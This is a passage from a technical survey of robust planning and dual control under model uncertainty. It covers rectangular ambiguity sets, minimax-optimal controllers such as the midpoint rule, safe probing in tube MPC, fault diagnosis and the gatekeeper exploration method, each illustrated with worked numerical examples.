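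Links between the probabilities can also come from the statistics. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, note that a confidence region for all the probabilities together usually limits their combined error, so a large error in one place leaves less room for errors elsewhere. In their other example, a patient's genetic background affects the chances of moving between many states of health.

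Rectangular sets suit problems where the probabilities can differ from one visit to the next. Iyengar compares road traffic with data networks. Road delays may have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, so it makes sense to allow for a new worst case, but a data packet returns to a node so quickly that the delays are probably the same as before.

### What exact planning over linked sets costs

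Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to derive a region that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. They proved that this problem is NP-hard for general sets, as is finding the worst case for even one fixed policy. A fast general algorithm for either would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. The boat has only two places to check, but in a large problem one hidden cause can help in some states and hurt in others, so the planner has to consider all the states together.

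Planners can still use a middle option, the s-rectangular set of models. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) illustrates it by writing a variable on every uncertain transition. If transitions share no variables, except as needed to make each action's probabilities add up to 1, the set is (s, a)-rectangular, and the worst case can be found separately for each state and action. If actions in the same state share a variable but different states do not, the set is s-rectangular. If different states share a variable, as with the water level, the set is not rectangular.

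An s-rectangular set can give each state one error budget to share among all its actions. Suppose the planner has the safe action worth 4 and two risky actions, each with the outcomes and estimates from before. The total absolute difference over both risky actions is at most 0.2. If the planner always picks the same risky action, the whole error may fall on it, and the value is 3. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, an error of 0.2 on either one lowers the average by only 1.5, so the value is 4.5, which is better than the safe action. Randomising helps because the errors can depend on the planner's rule but not on the result of the coin toss. With (s, a)-rectangular sets, both actions could be off by 0.2 at once, and randomising would not help.

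*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) solves such problems by picking a target value, computing the smallest error that would bring each action down to it, and adding these errors up. In the example, bringing one risky action down to 4.5 takes an error of 0.1, so bringing down both uses exactly the budget of 0.2. The true worst case is below the target if the total is under the budget, and above the target if the total is over, so a simple search over targets finds it. The algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning without ambiguity.

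According to Ho and colleagues, recent work has shown that these two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only ones under which the Bellman equation carries over without restrictions on the rewards. Even with rectangular sets, exact answers can be hard to compute. Suilen and Pérez study whether some policy can guarantee a given value when the set is (s, a)-rectangular and described by linear inequalities. With a fixed discount factor, a standard algorithm answers this in polynomial time. If the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game on graphs for which computer scientists have long sought such an algorithm.

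### Planning over a finite list of models

After an alarm, the planner may have only a short list of surviving models. The probabilities in different states are then usually linked, because each model fixes all of them. If two models disagree in 20 states, rectangular planning would allow about a million combinations of their probabilities, although only two of these are on the list.

Finding the worst case of a fixed policy is easy with a short list, since the planner can evaluate the policy under each model in turn. Finding the best policy is harder. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, describe exact methods that encode the policy in yes-or-no variables, and note that the problem is NP-hard. They also list several criteria that researchers have used. Suppose that two models of the risky action survive, one with the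 estimated probabilities (worth 6) and one with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 (worth 3):

| Criterion | Risky action | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value, with equal weight on both models | 4.5 | 4 | risky |
| Worst value | 3 | 4 | safe |
| Largest regret | 1 | 2 | risky |

Regret is the amount by which an action falls short of the best action under the same model. If the second model is true, the risky action loses 1 compared with the safe one, and if the first is true, the safe action loses 2, so minimising the largest regret means taking the risky action. A fourth criterion, based on percentiles, ranks policies by the value they reach with a given probability. If the second model has a weight of only 5 per cent and the designer requires 90 per cent, the planner can ignore that model and take the risky action. Averages and percentiles need weights for the models,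 which a designer may find hard to justify just after an alarm. Minimising regret needs no weights, but here it risks getting 3 when the safe action guarantees 4.

### Policies that learn from what happens

Iyengar's result that the planner can ignore the past fails for linked sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, gives a small example. One of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state with no reward. The system then returns to the start, and the planner chooses again. Two models still fit the data, and they differ in which action leads to the good state.

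A policy that follows the same rule on every visit can do no better than toss a coin each time, which is worth 2.37 at γ = 0.9. A policy with memory tosses a coin only on the first visit. From then on, it repeats that action if it led to the good state and takes the other action if it didn't. This is worth 4.29 under both models, not far below the 4.74 achievable by knowing the true model. An (s, a)-rectangular planner would value the problem at 0, because its set includes a model in which both actions lead to the bad state.

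The advantage of memory depends on which models are in the set. If the set also included every model in which the two actions' probabilities of leading to the good state add up to 1, it would include the one where both are 0.5. There is nothing to learn in that case, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Grand-Clément also shows that with linked sets there may be no policy that is best for every distribution over starting states, although an ordinary Markov decision process always has one.

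Discounting gives more weight to early mistakes. If the planner instead maximizes only the average reward over an unlimited time, the reward lost while learning can average out to zero. Wang and Si prove this for linked sets in which the true model never changes. They define regret as the total reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true model. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than time under every model in the set, no other policy has a better worst-case average. Many learning algorithms meet this condition, with regret that grows roughly like √T over T steps, so their loss per step shrinks towards zero. The planner then needs neither rectangular sets nor a robust Bellman equation.

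But a policy with a good long-run average reward can still do very badly at the start. Because learning algorithms never stop experimenting, their total shortfall can grow without limit even while the shortfall per step shrinks to zero. Wang and Si therefore combine robust planning with learning. Their policy starts each stretch of time by acting optimally for the worst model in the set, and it continually tests that model with a method that stays valid at every step, like the e-processes described earlier. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to a learning algorithm until the stretch ends. Later stretches are longer, and their tests allow a lower probability of false alarm. The expected total reward then never falls more than a fixed amount below the total that the worst-case average reward would give over the same time.

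All this assumes that the system can recover from its mistakes. Wang and Si require that, under every model, some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the system eventually leaves for good whatever the policy. They construct a case without such a condition in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. The same would happen in Grand-Clément's example if the bad state had no way back. A planner that tossed a coin on the first visit would get stuck in the bad state half the time, and would then learn which action was good too late to use it.

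## Should the controller wait for information or probe for it?

The controllers described so far learn only from the data their actions happen to produce. A controller can also probe, which means choosing an action partly for the information it will give about the model. A driver probes by touching the brakes on an empty stretch of road to find out whether it is icy.

Probing usually worsens control briefly and may improve it afterwards. In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for this trade-off, in which an action both steers the system and affects what the controller learns about it.

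### Caution and the turn-off effect

Uncertainty about the effect of an action can make a controller act less strongly or more strongly. Caution means acting less strongly, because a strong action can do a lot of harm if the model is wrong. Probing often means acting more strongly, because the disturbance hides the effect of a weak action. The conflict between them already appears in a system with one unknown number:

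x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

With no input the state stays where it is, apart from the disturbance. Suppose the controller's estimate of b is normally distributed with mean m = 0.1 and variance P = 1, so that even the sign of b is doubtful, and the disturbance has variance 1. The expected square of the next state is then

(x + m·u)² + P·u² + 1

The term P·u² is the penalty for not knowing b. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression, which gives u = −m·x/(m² + P). Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, credits Åström and Helmersson with a rule of this form for the same system. A certainty-equivalent controller treats the estimate of 0.1 as exact and applies u = −x/m.

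The input also determines how much the controller learns. After one reading, the variance of b falls to P/(1 + P·u²), a formula from Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*. At x = 2 the options compare as follows:

| Input | Expected square of the next state | Standard deviation of b afterwards |
|---|---|---|
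| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| −0.2 (cautious) | 4.96 | 0.98 |
| −2 (a probe) | 8.24 | 0.45 |
| −20 (certainty-equivalent) | 401 | 0.05 |

The cautious controller does almost nothing, so it learns almost nothing about b and is just as cautious at the next step. Control engineers call this the turn-off effect. It can last until disturbances push the state so far away that even a cautious input is large enough to be informative. The probe makes the expected square at the next step 3.28 higher than the cautious input does. But a controller that knew b could bring the expected square down to 1 at every later step, so the probe is better over a long run.

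A dual controller weighs waiting against probing by planning over its future knowledge. It treats the mean and variance of its estimate as part of the state and solves a Bellman equation over that expanded state. Wang and colleagues note that this equation generally has no closed-form solution, even with a single unknown number and no dynamics, and that most published solutions are approximate or numerical.

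Doing nothing is sometimes the right policy. Jia studies a controller that faces an unknown gain h between −H and H. It acts for a time T in noise of unit strength and can learn h only through its own actions. The ideal action is −h, so without information the natural choice is zero. Taking no action has the best worst case exactly when H⁴·T ≤ 1/2. For T = 1, this means H is at most about 0.84, and making T 16 times as long halves that threshold. Below the threshold, the controller doesn't have enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

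The controller also stops learning in two earlier examples, with different consequences. In the scalar system with unknown a, good control brought the state to −0.04, and the next reading could only limit a to a window 50 wide. The wide window does little harm, because an error in a also has almost no effect at such a small state, and the next disturbance will probably move the state away from zero. In the choice between a risky and a safe action, however, no disturbance will make the robust planner try the risky one and start collecting the roughly 540 trials it needs. If the true values are 6 for the risky action and 4 for the safe one, the planner loses 2 at every decision.

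### What information is worth to a worst-case planner

Information can have value only if the planner may choose later actions after seeing earlier results. A plan fixed in advance takes the same actions whatever the data turn out to be, so observing the data cannot change its reward.

Even then, its value depends on what the planner wants to guarantee. Suppose two models survive, one in which the risky action is worth 6 and one in which it is worth 3. The planner faces ten decisions, and for simplicity a single trial reveals which model is right:

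| Plan | Total if risky is worth 6 | Total if risky is worth 3 | Guaranteed total | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Seven risky and three safe, fixed in advance | 54 | 33 | 33 | 7 |
| Risky once, then whichever is better | 60 | 39 | 39 | 1 |

A planner that maximises its guaranteed total still does not experiment, because the safe action guarantees 40 and no plan can earn more than that if the risky action is worth only 3. A planner that minimises its largest regret experiments immediately. By reacting to the result, it limits that regret to 1, compared with 7 for the best fixed plan.

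A single trial would not actually be enough to tell the two models apart, since they differ only in their probabilities for the same three outcomes. It takes about 65 to 80 trials on average to make one model 20 times as likely as the other. Each trial loses 1 if the risky action is the worse one, so experimenting is worthwhile only if the planner faces many more decisions than the number of trials needed.

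Information raises a worst-case guarantee when the surviving models have different best actions and no single action is good enough under all of them. In Grand-Clément's example with two actions, remembering the result of the first action raised the guaranteed value from 2.37 to 4.29. Most of the tube controllers described earlier ignore this benefit when they plan. They use each new reading when it arrives, but they plan as if the current consistent set will last until the end of the plan, so they choose inputs without considering what the resulting readings could reveal.

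### When waiting is the best policy

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) gives an exact answer for the scalar system with unknown a. It assumes that disturbances stay between −1 and 1 and that a is constant but could be anything from −Δ to Δ. The state starts at 0, the controller measures it exactly, and the input has no limit. Under these assumptions, the best any controller can guarantee is that the state's absolute value never exceeds 1 + Δ.

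No controller can do better. Whatever the first input, a disturbance of size 1 in the same direction moves the state to a distance of at least 1 from zero. The controller learns nothing about a from this reading, because a multiplied an initial state of 0. Whatever the second input, either a = Δ or a = −Δ pushes the state in the same direction as that input, by at least Δ. Another disturbance of size 1 in that direction then brings the state to a distance of at least 1 + Δ from zero.

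A controller that never probes achieves this peak. It keeps the interval of values of a that fit the data and acts as if the midpoint were true:

u = −(midpoint)·x

A fixed linear rule u = −k·x cannot replace the midpoint rule once Δ reaches 1. Under a fixed rule, the next state is (a − k)x + w, so the state stays bounded only if a − k is between −1 and 1. No single k satisfies this for every possible a when those values span a range of 2 or more. The midpoint rule avoids the problem because its gain changes as the data narrow the interval.

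The designer of the scalar system knew from the start that a was between −2 and 2, so Δ is 2 and the guaranteed peak is 3. Suppose the first disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1. The midpoint is 0, so the controller applies no input. These are some of the possible results:

| Next state | Values of a that still fit | Width times state | New input | Largest state after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
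| 3 | 2 only | 0 | −6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 2.25 | −1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

A jump to 3 is possible only if a is 2, so the jump reveals a, and from then on the state stays within 1 of zero. A smaller jump leaves more uncertainty about a, but the state is also smaller, so that uncertainty has less effect.

Ho defines the exposure as the width of the interval times the size of the state, which is how far apart the surviving models' predictions for the next state can be. Since the controller aims at the midpoint, the size of the next state is at most half the exposure plus 1. Ho proves that the exposure never exceeds the width of the interval one step earlier, which is at most 2Δ. Let r be half the exposure and y the next state. The prediction error caused by the wrong value of a lies between −r and r, and once y is observed, the error must also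 lie within 1 of y. If these two conditions leave a range of length μ, then μ·|y| ≤ 2r by algebra. Dividing both sides by the size of the old state gives the new exposure on the left and the old width on the right.

In the scalar example, the input never exceeds 6 because the midpoint is at most 2 and the state at most 3. A controller that started at rest and used this rule would therefore have respected the state limit of 4 and the input limit of 6, given only the physical range of a. The tubes with a single gain could not handle a range wider than 1.5.

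However, the next state can be larger when the controller starts farther from zero. From a state x with |x| ≥ 1, it can reach 1 + Δ|x|, which is 7.8 if the controller discards all its data at x = 3.4. If the controller keeps the alarm reading, the midpoint rule gives the earlier input of −5.44 and a next state of at most 2.36. The parameter a must also stay constant, because if it can change at every step, no controller can guarantee a finite peak once Δ reaches 1.

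### What probing and early commitment cost

With Δ = 2, Ho's results give the following worst cases for other strategies:

| Strategy | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Act on the midpoint, no probing | 3 |
| Start with a probe of 0.5, then act on the midpoint | 4 |
| Explore, then commit to one estimate | at least 5, and unlimited if no probe exceeds 1 |
| Always act on one end of the interval | at least 7 |
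| Any fixed linear gain | unlimited |

A probe of 0.5 and a disturbance of 1 move the state from 0 to 1.5. The controller has taken on risk but still knows nothing about a, because the probe gives information only at the next step. If a is 2 and another disturbance of 1 follows, the state reaches 4.

Committing to an estimate is worse. While the state is 0, disturbances can cancel any input of size 1 or less, so the state stays at 0 and even a very long exploration phase yields no data. When the controller then commits to an estimate, the true a can differ from it by 2, in which case the state grows without limit. Disturbances can't fully cancel larger probes, but these push the state further out before the controller knows a.

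Many learning algorithms use optimism, which means acting on whichever surviving model predicts the best result. Optimism gives no guidance here, because a controller that knew the value of a could do equally well whatever that value was. The algorithm's choice then depends on how it breaks ties, and if it always picks an end of the interval, it can be wrong about a by the interval's full width.

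The midpoint rule is a special case of a more general design. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem into two parts. One part returns a robust controller for any given model. The other, called consistent model chasing, picks a model that still fits the data and changes that choice no more than the data require. The chosen model does not have to be the true one. As long as it fits the data, the system behaves as the model allows, so the robust controller for that model works. If new data rule the model out, the controller has fewer possible models left to consider.

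They turn this into a limit on the total number of mistakes, meaning steps at which the system misses its requirement:

M·(2γD/ρ + 1)

Here D is the size of the initial set of models, ρ is the model error that the robust controller tolerates, and M is the number of mistakes it can make under such an error. The factor γ measures how efficiently the second part moves its choice, and it is 1 when the choice is a midpoint. In 900 simulated tests of swinging up a pole on a cart with very uncertain parameters, the method did only marginally worse than the best controller that knew the true model.

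But a guarantee of finitely many mistakes still allows some, and the general bounds are loose. For the scalar system with Δ = 2, the general bound on the state is about 86, while the exact value is 3. Ho's exact result covers only one state variable. For n state variables, the exact value is unknown, but Ho conjectures that the best guaranteed peak grows roughly like Δⁿ, since the worst case can include about one jump for each direction.

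### When the effect of the input is unknown

The discussion so far assumes that the controller knows exactly what its input does. If the state coefficient a is unknown, the controller can learn about it without acting, because a multiplies the state and disturbances move the state anyway. But an unknown input effect b multiplies the input, so when the input is zero, the data contain no information about b, however far the state moves. In *Minimax optimal dual control*, Rantzer (2026) gives this as a reason for treating the input effect as the central unknown in dual control.

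Suppose instead that a is known to be 2 and b is either 1 or −1, with the same goal of a low peak. The controller starts at 0. An input just above 1 reveals the sign of b, because the two signs lead to states on opposite sides of zero whatever the disturbance. The state reaches at most just over 2, and the controller can then keep it within 1 of zero. If the controller waits one step, a disturbance can move the state to 1, and the same probe can then lead to a state just over 4. After two steps of waiting, the state can be at 3, and the probe can lead to just over 8. Probing early is better here because waiting brings no information.

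Rantzer solves a related problem for systems with several state variables and one input. The state dynamics are known, but the effect of the input is known only to lie within bounds, and its sign can be unknown. The controller has to keep the sum of squared states and inputs below a fixed multiple of the sum of squared disturbances. Its policy is certainty-equivalent when the data are sufficient and adds a random term to the input when they are not.

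The policy also sets a minimum for the average squared input. This minimum depends on how much the state would grow without control. If the state would shrink fast enough, the minimum is not positive and the controller can wait. In a simulation of an unstable system that started close to its stable direction, the controller did nothing for the first three steps, then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the unknown effect.

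*On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) gives an explicit control rule whose random term is partly a hedge against pushing the state in the wrong direction. With one state variable, the next state is ax + bu plus a disturbance, where a = ±α, b = ±1 and both signs are unknown. An input u of size α|x| either cancels ax or doubles it. If the controller always picks the same direction, the worst-case square of the next state before the disturbance is 4α²x². If it picks the direction by a coin toss, the expected square is 2α²x² whatever the signs. Doing nothing would give only α²x², but the controller would learn nothing about b.

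As evidence accumulates, the rule becomes more likely to choose the direction that the data support, and it stops randomising when the evidence reaches a threshold of 2α²x². The threshold grows with the size of the state, so the controller needs more evidence to commit when the state is far from zero. With α = 2, the best guaranteed ratio of state size to disturbance size, each measured as the root of the summed squares, is 2 + √5, or about 4.2. If the signs were known, it would be 1.

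The two lines of work also measure success differently, which matters even when b is known. Suppose that Δ = 2, a is 1, and the first disturbance is 1/3, with none after it. The midpoint rule applies no input because the midpoint is 0, so the state stays at 1/3. Each reading fits every a from −2 to 4, so the controller never learns anything. The peak is only 1/3, but the sum of squared states grows without limit, so the midpoint rule has no finite guarantee under Rantzer's kind of criterion. Conversely, Ho constructs a controller with ever larger probes at ever longer intervals, whose average loss tends to zero although its peak has no limit. A guarantee about accumulated loss therefore doesn't ensure that the state stays within a hard limit.

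### What changes when disturbances are random

Probing can add little to the total cost when disturbances are random, because they are not chosen to combine with the unknown parameters in the worst way. The standard test problem has a linear system, Gaussian disturbances and a cost that adds up squared states and squared inputs. Regret here means extra cost instead of lost reward. According to the review in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026), certainty equivalence with random noise added to the input has regret that grows roughly like √T over T steps. For fully unknown systems, no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

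If the input matrix is known, certainty equivalence needs no continuing exploration, and its regret grows only like a power of log T. Similarly, in the worst-case results, a controller that knew the effect of its input could learn a without probing. After a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log²T is about 190, though the constant factors also matter.

Vignola and colleagues ask more generally when a controller can do without exploration. Data from a fixed rule u = −k·x constrain only a − k·b, as in the earlier example with u = −1.6x. They require the same control to be optimal for every model with the same a − k·b. If the next state in that example is pure disturbance, every surviving model has a = 1.6b. If the objective depends only on the state, the best input under each model is −(a/b)x = −1.6x, so the remaining uncertainty is harmless.

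A cost on the input changes this. Suppose the cost at each step is x² + u², and the controller's model has a = 1.6 and b = 1. The best rule for that model is about u = −1.19x. If the true values are a = 1.005 and b = 0.5, the state evolves under this rule exactly as the model predicts, so no reading will contradict the model. The best rule for the true values is about u = −0.79x, and the controller's cost stays about 12 per cent higher than necessary indefinitely. Adding a small random signal to the input would reveal the error, because the signal changes the next state by half as much as the model predicts.

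Economists have studied the same problem. Keller and Rady, whose work Jia reviews, call an action "confounding" if it can keep a decision maker from ever learning. In *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026) trace economic work on learning an unknown response to one's own actions back to Prescott (1972), who emphasised the trade-off between current performance and experimentation. Kiefer and Nyarko later proved that optimal policies exist when the inputs and costs are bounded, and most work since has been computational or approximate.

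In some problems, probing has no value. In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse showed, for a class of problems with quadratic costs, that certainty equivalence is optimal if the inputs do not affect the uncertainty of the estimates. This condition holds, for example, when a controller knows a linear system exactly and estimates its state from sensors with constant Gaussian noise. It fails when b is unknown, as the variance formula above shows. Dual control can also matter when the model is known but the sensors are better in some states than in others, because moving the state then changes how well the controller can measure it (*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, 2026).

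The stochastic results assume more than a controller usually has after an alarm. The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues starts with a rule that already stabilises the true system, adds random inputs for a short time, and returns permanently to the original rule if the estimates or the state go outside set limits. The guarantee concerns expected cost and does not keep the state within hard limits. In the scalar example, u = −1.6x could serve as the starting rule, but only because the alarm reading has narrowed the range of a.

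## How can a controller probe safely, and when is that impossible?

A robust controller usually has several inputs that are acceptable under every surviving model, and some reveal more about the system than others. Probing is safe if the controller picks only from these inputs, and the tube can already be used to check whether an input is acceptable. The designer still has to make the planner prefer informative inputs and decide how much performance to give up for them.

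In some systems this approach fails because every informative input permanently reduces the safety margin. The controller can run out of margin before it learns anything useful.

### Requiring the input to vary

The most direct design forces the input to keep varying. *Persistently Exciting Tube MPC* (Hernandez and Trodden, 2017) splits the input into a regulating part, which steers the system to its target, and a small probing part. It treats the probing part as another bounded disturbance, so an ordinary tube covers it.

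In the scalar system with a between 1.2 and 2 and the rule u = −1.6x, adding a probe of size at most p to the input raises the bound on the next state to 0.4|x| + 1 + p. The tube then settles at a radius of (1 + p)/0.6, which is 1.67 without probing, 2 for p = 0.2 and about 3.2 for p = 0.9. At p = 0.9 the total input can come close to its limit of 6, so this rule leaves almost no room for larger probes.

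The probing part also has to be varied enough to be persistently exciting. Hernandez and Trodden arrange the last 16 probes into 11 overlapping windows of six, write each window as a vector w and require

Σ w·wᵀ − ρ₀·I > 0

with ρ₀ = 0.05. In other words, the windows together must contain some of every possible pattern of six inputs. A zero or constant signal fails this test. The constraint is not convex, which makes the planning problem harder. If a signal passes, so does its mirror image, but their average is zero and fails.

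Repeating the probe from 11 steps earlier always satisfies the constraint, so the controller always has a valid probe. But if the planner chooses a different probe, it may find no valid one at the next step. Hernandez and Trodden prevent this by checking five steps further ahead.

The simulated system was stable, with two states and one input. Probes were at most 0.2, against an input limit of 4. The initial parameter errors, between 9 and 82 per cent, had disappeared by the sixth step. The simulation had no noise, so a few sufficiently different readings determined the parameters exactly.

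Disturbances make small probes much less effective. Suppose a and b are both unknown in the scalar system, and the controller adds probes p₁ and p₂ to the rule u = −1.6x at two successive steps. The determinant in the earlier volume bound is x₁p₂ − x₂p₁. With probes of 0.2 and states within the limit of 4, its magnitude is at most 1.6, so the upper bound on the area of the consistent set is at least 2.5. This is larger than the area of 0.8 that remained after the alarm reading alone.

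The constraint also forces the controller to probe whether or not the information is useful. In the simulation, the state stayed in a region around its target but never settled on it. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* argues that excitation constraints in general can cause excessive probing once little uncertainty is left.

### Rewarding a smaller consistent set

A planner can instead estimate how much a probe would improve later control. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* does this with two tubes. The robust tube covers every model in the current consistent set, and the predicted tube covers only the models that would probably still fit the data after the next reading. The planner minimises the worst-case cost over the predicted tube for the first few steps, so a probe lowers the predicted cost if it would rule out the models that are hardest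 to control. The state and input limits apply to the robust tube, so a wrong prediction cannot cause a violation.

A small example shows how this objective leads to probing. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t), where b is between 0.5 and 1.5 and the disturbance w(t) is at most 0.1. The state starts at 0 and should stay there for one step, then move to 3. The cost is the worst-case distance from the target, summed over both steps. The planner uses b = 1 to predict the next reading.

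| First input | Worst distance from 0 | Values of b expected to survive | Worst distance from 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

A moderate probe has the lowest total. If the target stayed at 0, the best first input would be 0, because knowing b more accurately would not help.

The 2020 design was tested in simulation on a system with two states and two unknown parameters. A passive controller, which learns only from the data that arrive anyway, had a cost of 6.04, compared with 4.49 for a predicted tube two steps long and 4.21 for one five steps long. One input's effect was very uncertain, so the passive controller hardly used that input and learned little about it. The two-step version ended with a consistent set about as large as the passive controller's, but it had narrowed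 the range of the parameter that mattered more for performance. The average solving time rose from 0.04 seconds to about 1 second, because the inputs now affect the set of models as well as the state.

That design also overestimates what a probe will reveal, because it predicts the exact intersection of the old set with the new inequalities, while the controller's real update encloses that intersection in a shape with fixed faces. Parsi and colleagues remove this error by putting the real update into the planning problem, using the same duality method as the tube algorithm described earlier.

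Four controllers were compared on 500 random combinations of parameters and disturbances. The exact version generally had the lowest costs, though it did badly in a few cases where the initial parameter estimate was far from the truth. In one run, the costs were 184.8 for a passive controller, 47.3 for the older approximation and 43.5 for the exact version. Part of the gap may come from the passive controller's different type of tube. A probing controller with that same type of tube had a cost of 63.0, so probing itself cut the cost by about two thirds in this run. All four controllers kept within the limits.

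### Telling a list of faults apart

When the surviving models form a short list of possible faults, the controller can try to identify the right one. Engineers call this active fault diagnosis. A set-based version searches for the least disruptive input sequence that keeps the state within its limits under every model on the list and ensures that no two models could produce the same readings.

Suppose the scalar system has a = 0.5 and an actuator that either works normally (b = 1) or has lost 60 per cent of its strength (b = 0.4). From x = 0, an input u leads to a state within 1 of u if the actuator is normal and within 1 of 0.4u if it is weak. The two ranges separate only if u is greater than 3.33, but any input above 3 could push a normal system past the limit of 4, so no single safe input can guarantee a diagnosis.

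Two inputs can safely show whether the actuator is normal or weak. The controller first applies −2, which leads to a state between −3 and −1 if the actuator is normal and between −1.8 and 0.2 if it is weak. It then applies 3.4. The state cannot exceed 3.9, and from any given state after the first input, the ranges for a normal and a weak actuator do not overlap. From −1.5, for example, a normal actuator leads to a state between 1.65 and 3.65, and a weak one to a state between −0.39 and 1.61.

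The search gets harder as the list of models grows. Eight models form 28 pairs, and even with a single state variable, either model's range in a pair can lie above the other's. That gives up to 2²⁸, or about 270 million, combinations.

If the controller can't safely identify the fault, it may still be able to rule out some of the possibilities. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies a system in which one of eight components has a fault that pushes it steadily towards its limit. The controller can run normally for a fixed number of steps, inspecting one component per step with a noisy sensor. It must then divide its countermeasures among all the components it has not cleared, and its output per step is 1 divided by the number of those components.

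The controller clears a component when the readings are a million times more likely if the component is sound than if it is faulty. The natural logarithm of this ratio measures the evidence in nats, so the threshold is 13.8 nats. In Saligrama's simulation, an inspection of a sound component yields 3.1 nats on average. With 36 inspections for eight components, each gets four or five, which is barely enough to reach the threshold.

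In 100,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the controller identified the faulty component in only 11 per cent, and its list still had 3.6 components on average. Its output averaged 0.39 per step, compared with 0.16 for a controller that never cleared any component and 1 for one that was given the fault's location.

### The gatekeeper method

Instead of changing the main planner, a designer can generate informative manoeuvres separately and decide case by case whether to allow them. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, do this for a robot that has to complete a mission within a cost budget. At each planning time the method goes through these steps:

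1. Compute a backup trajectory to the goal, with a tube that respects the limits under every surviving model.
2. Compute several informative trajectories, lasting 2, 4, 6 seconds and so on. Each one trades mission cost against a measure of how strongly it excites all the unknown parameters, and each has to end on the backup trajectory.
3. Build a tube around each informative trajectory and reject the trajectory if its tube breaks a limit.
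4. Add the cost so far, the cost of the remaining backup trajectory and the extra cost of the informative segment. Reject the trajectory if the total exceeds the budget.
5. Score the remaining trajectories by how much they should shrink the consistent set, with a discount for longer ones, and commit to the best. If none remains, follow the backup trajectory for 2 seconds.
6. Update the consistent set with the new data, recompute the backup trajectory and repeat.

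If the first backup trajectory is within the budget, the whole mission is safe and stays within it. The proof assumes that the robot stays inside each tube, and that a smaller consistent set never makes the backup use more of the budget. Without the second assumption, recomputing the backup after the check in step 4 could push the mission over budget.

Naveed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) with uncertain air drag. They set the budget at 110 per cent of the cost of a robust plan that never learns. With one unknown drag coefficient, a 6-second informative trajectory shrank the coefficient's range by 88 per cent, and the mission cost 82.5 per cent as much as the robust plan. With two unknown coefficients, the ranges shrank by 34 and 89 per cent, and the mission cost 81.3 per cent as much.

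The paper acknowledges several gaps. The method does not apply the safety limits to the informative trajectories until step 3, so it had to reject many of them in the second study, which took place in a narrow corridor. As a result, one of the ranges shrank by only 34 per cent. The predicted shrinkage also assumes that the robot follows its planned path exactly. Finally, the method does not estimate how much money or time a smaller set would save, so it can use the budget on information that brings no benefit.

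The predicted shrinkage can also be too pessimistic. The prediction keeps every parameter value whose effect on a reading differs from the true value's effect by at most twice the disturbance bound, in either direction. With one unknown, this makes the predicted window twice as wide as the real one. In the scalar system at x = 3.4, the predicted window would be 1.18 wide, but the alarm reading had already narrowed the range to 0.8. The method would therefore have predicted no benefit from the next reading, which actually reduced the range to 0.59.

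*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, adds a second way to predict the shrinkage. The planner simulates each manoeuvre many times with randomly chosen parameters and disturbances, which accounts for departures from the planned path but takes more computing. It also tightens the safety check by requiring the tube of an informative manoeuvre to end inside the tube of the backup. A version for car racing, where no backup is safe by construction, tests manoeuvres on random samples and gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The planner still ignores the safety limits when it generates informative manoeuvres.

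The budget now covers only the predicted extra cost of exploring. This removes the need to assume that the backup's cost never increases, but it weakens the guarantee because the actual extra cost can exceed the prediction.

The earlier studies compared the method only with a controller that never learns, so the savings could have come from learning in general instead of from probing. The follow-up separates the two in three new quadrotor scenarios. Mission costs are percentages of the cost without learning:

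| Controller | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without probing | 70.9 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Fixed weight on information | 91.3 | 81.5 | 80.8 |
| Gatekeeper | 64.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |

Most of the saving came from learning without probing. Probing saved a further 7 points in the first scenario and 1 point or less in the others. The controller with a fixed weight on information shrank the consistent set the most in every scenario but still had a higher cost than the controller that didn't probe.

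### When the evidence comes too late

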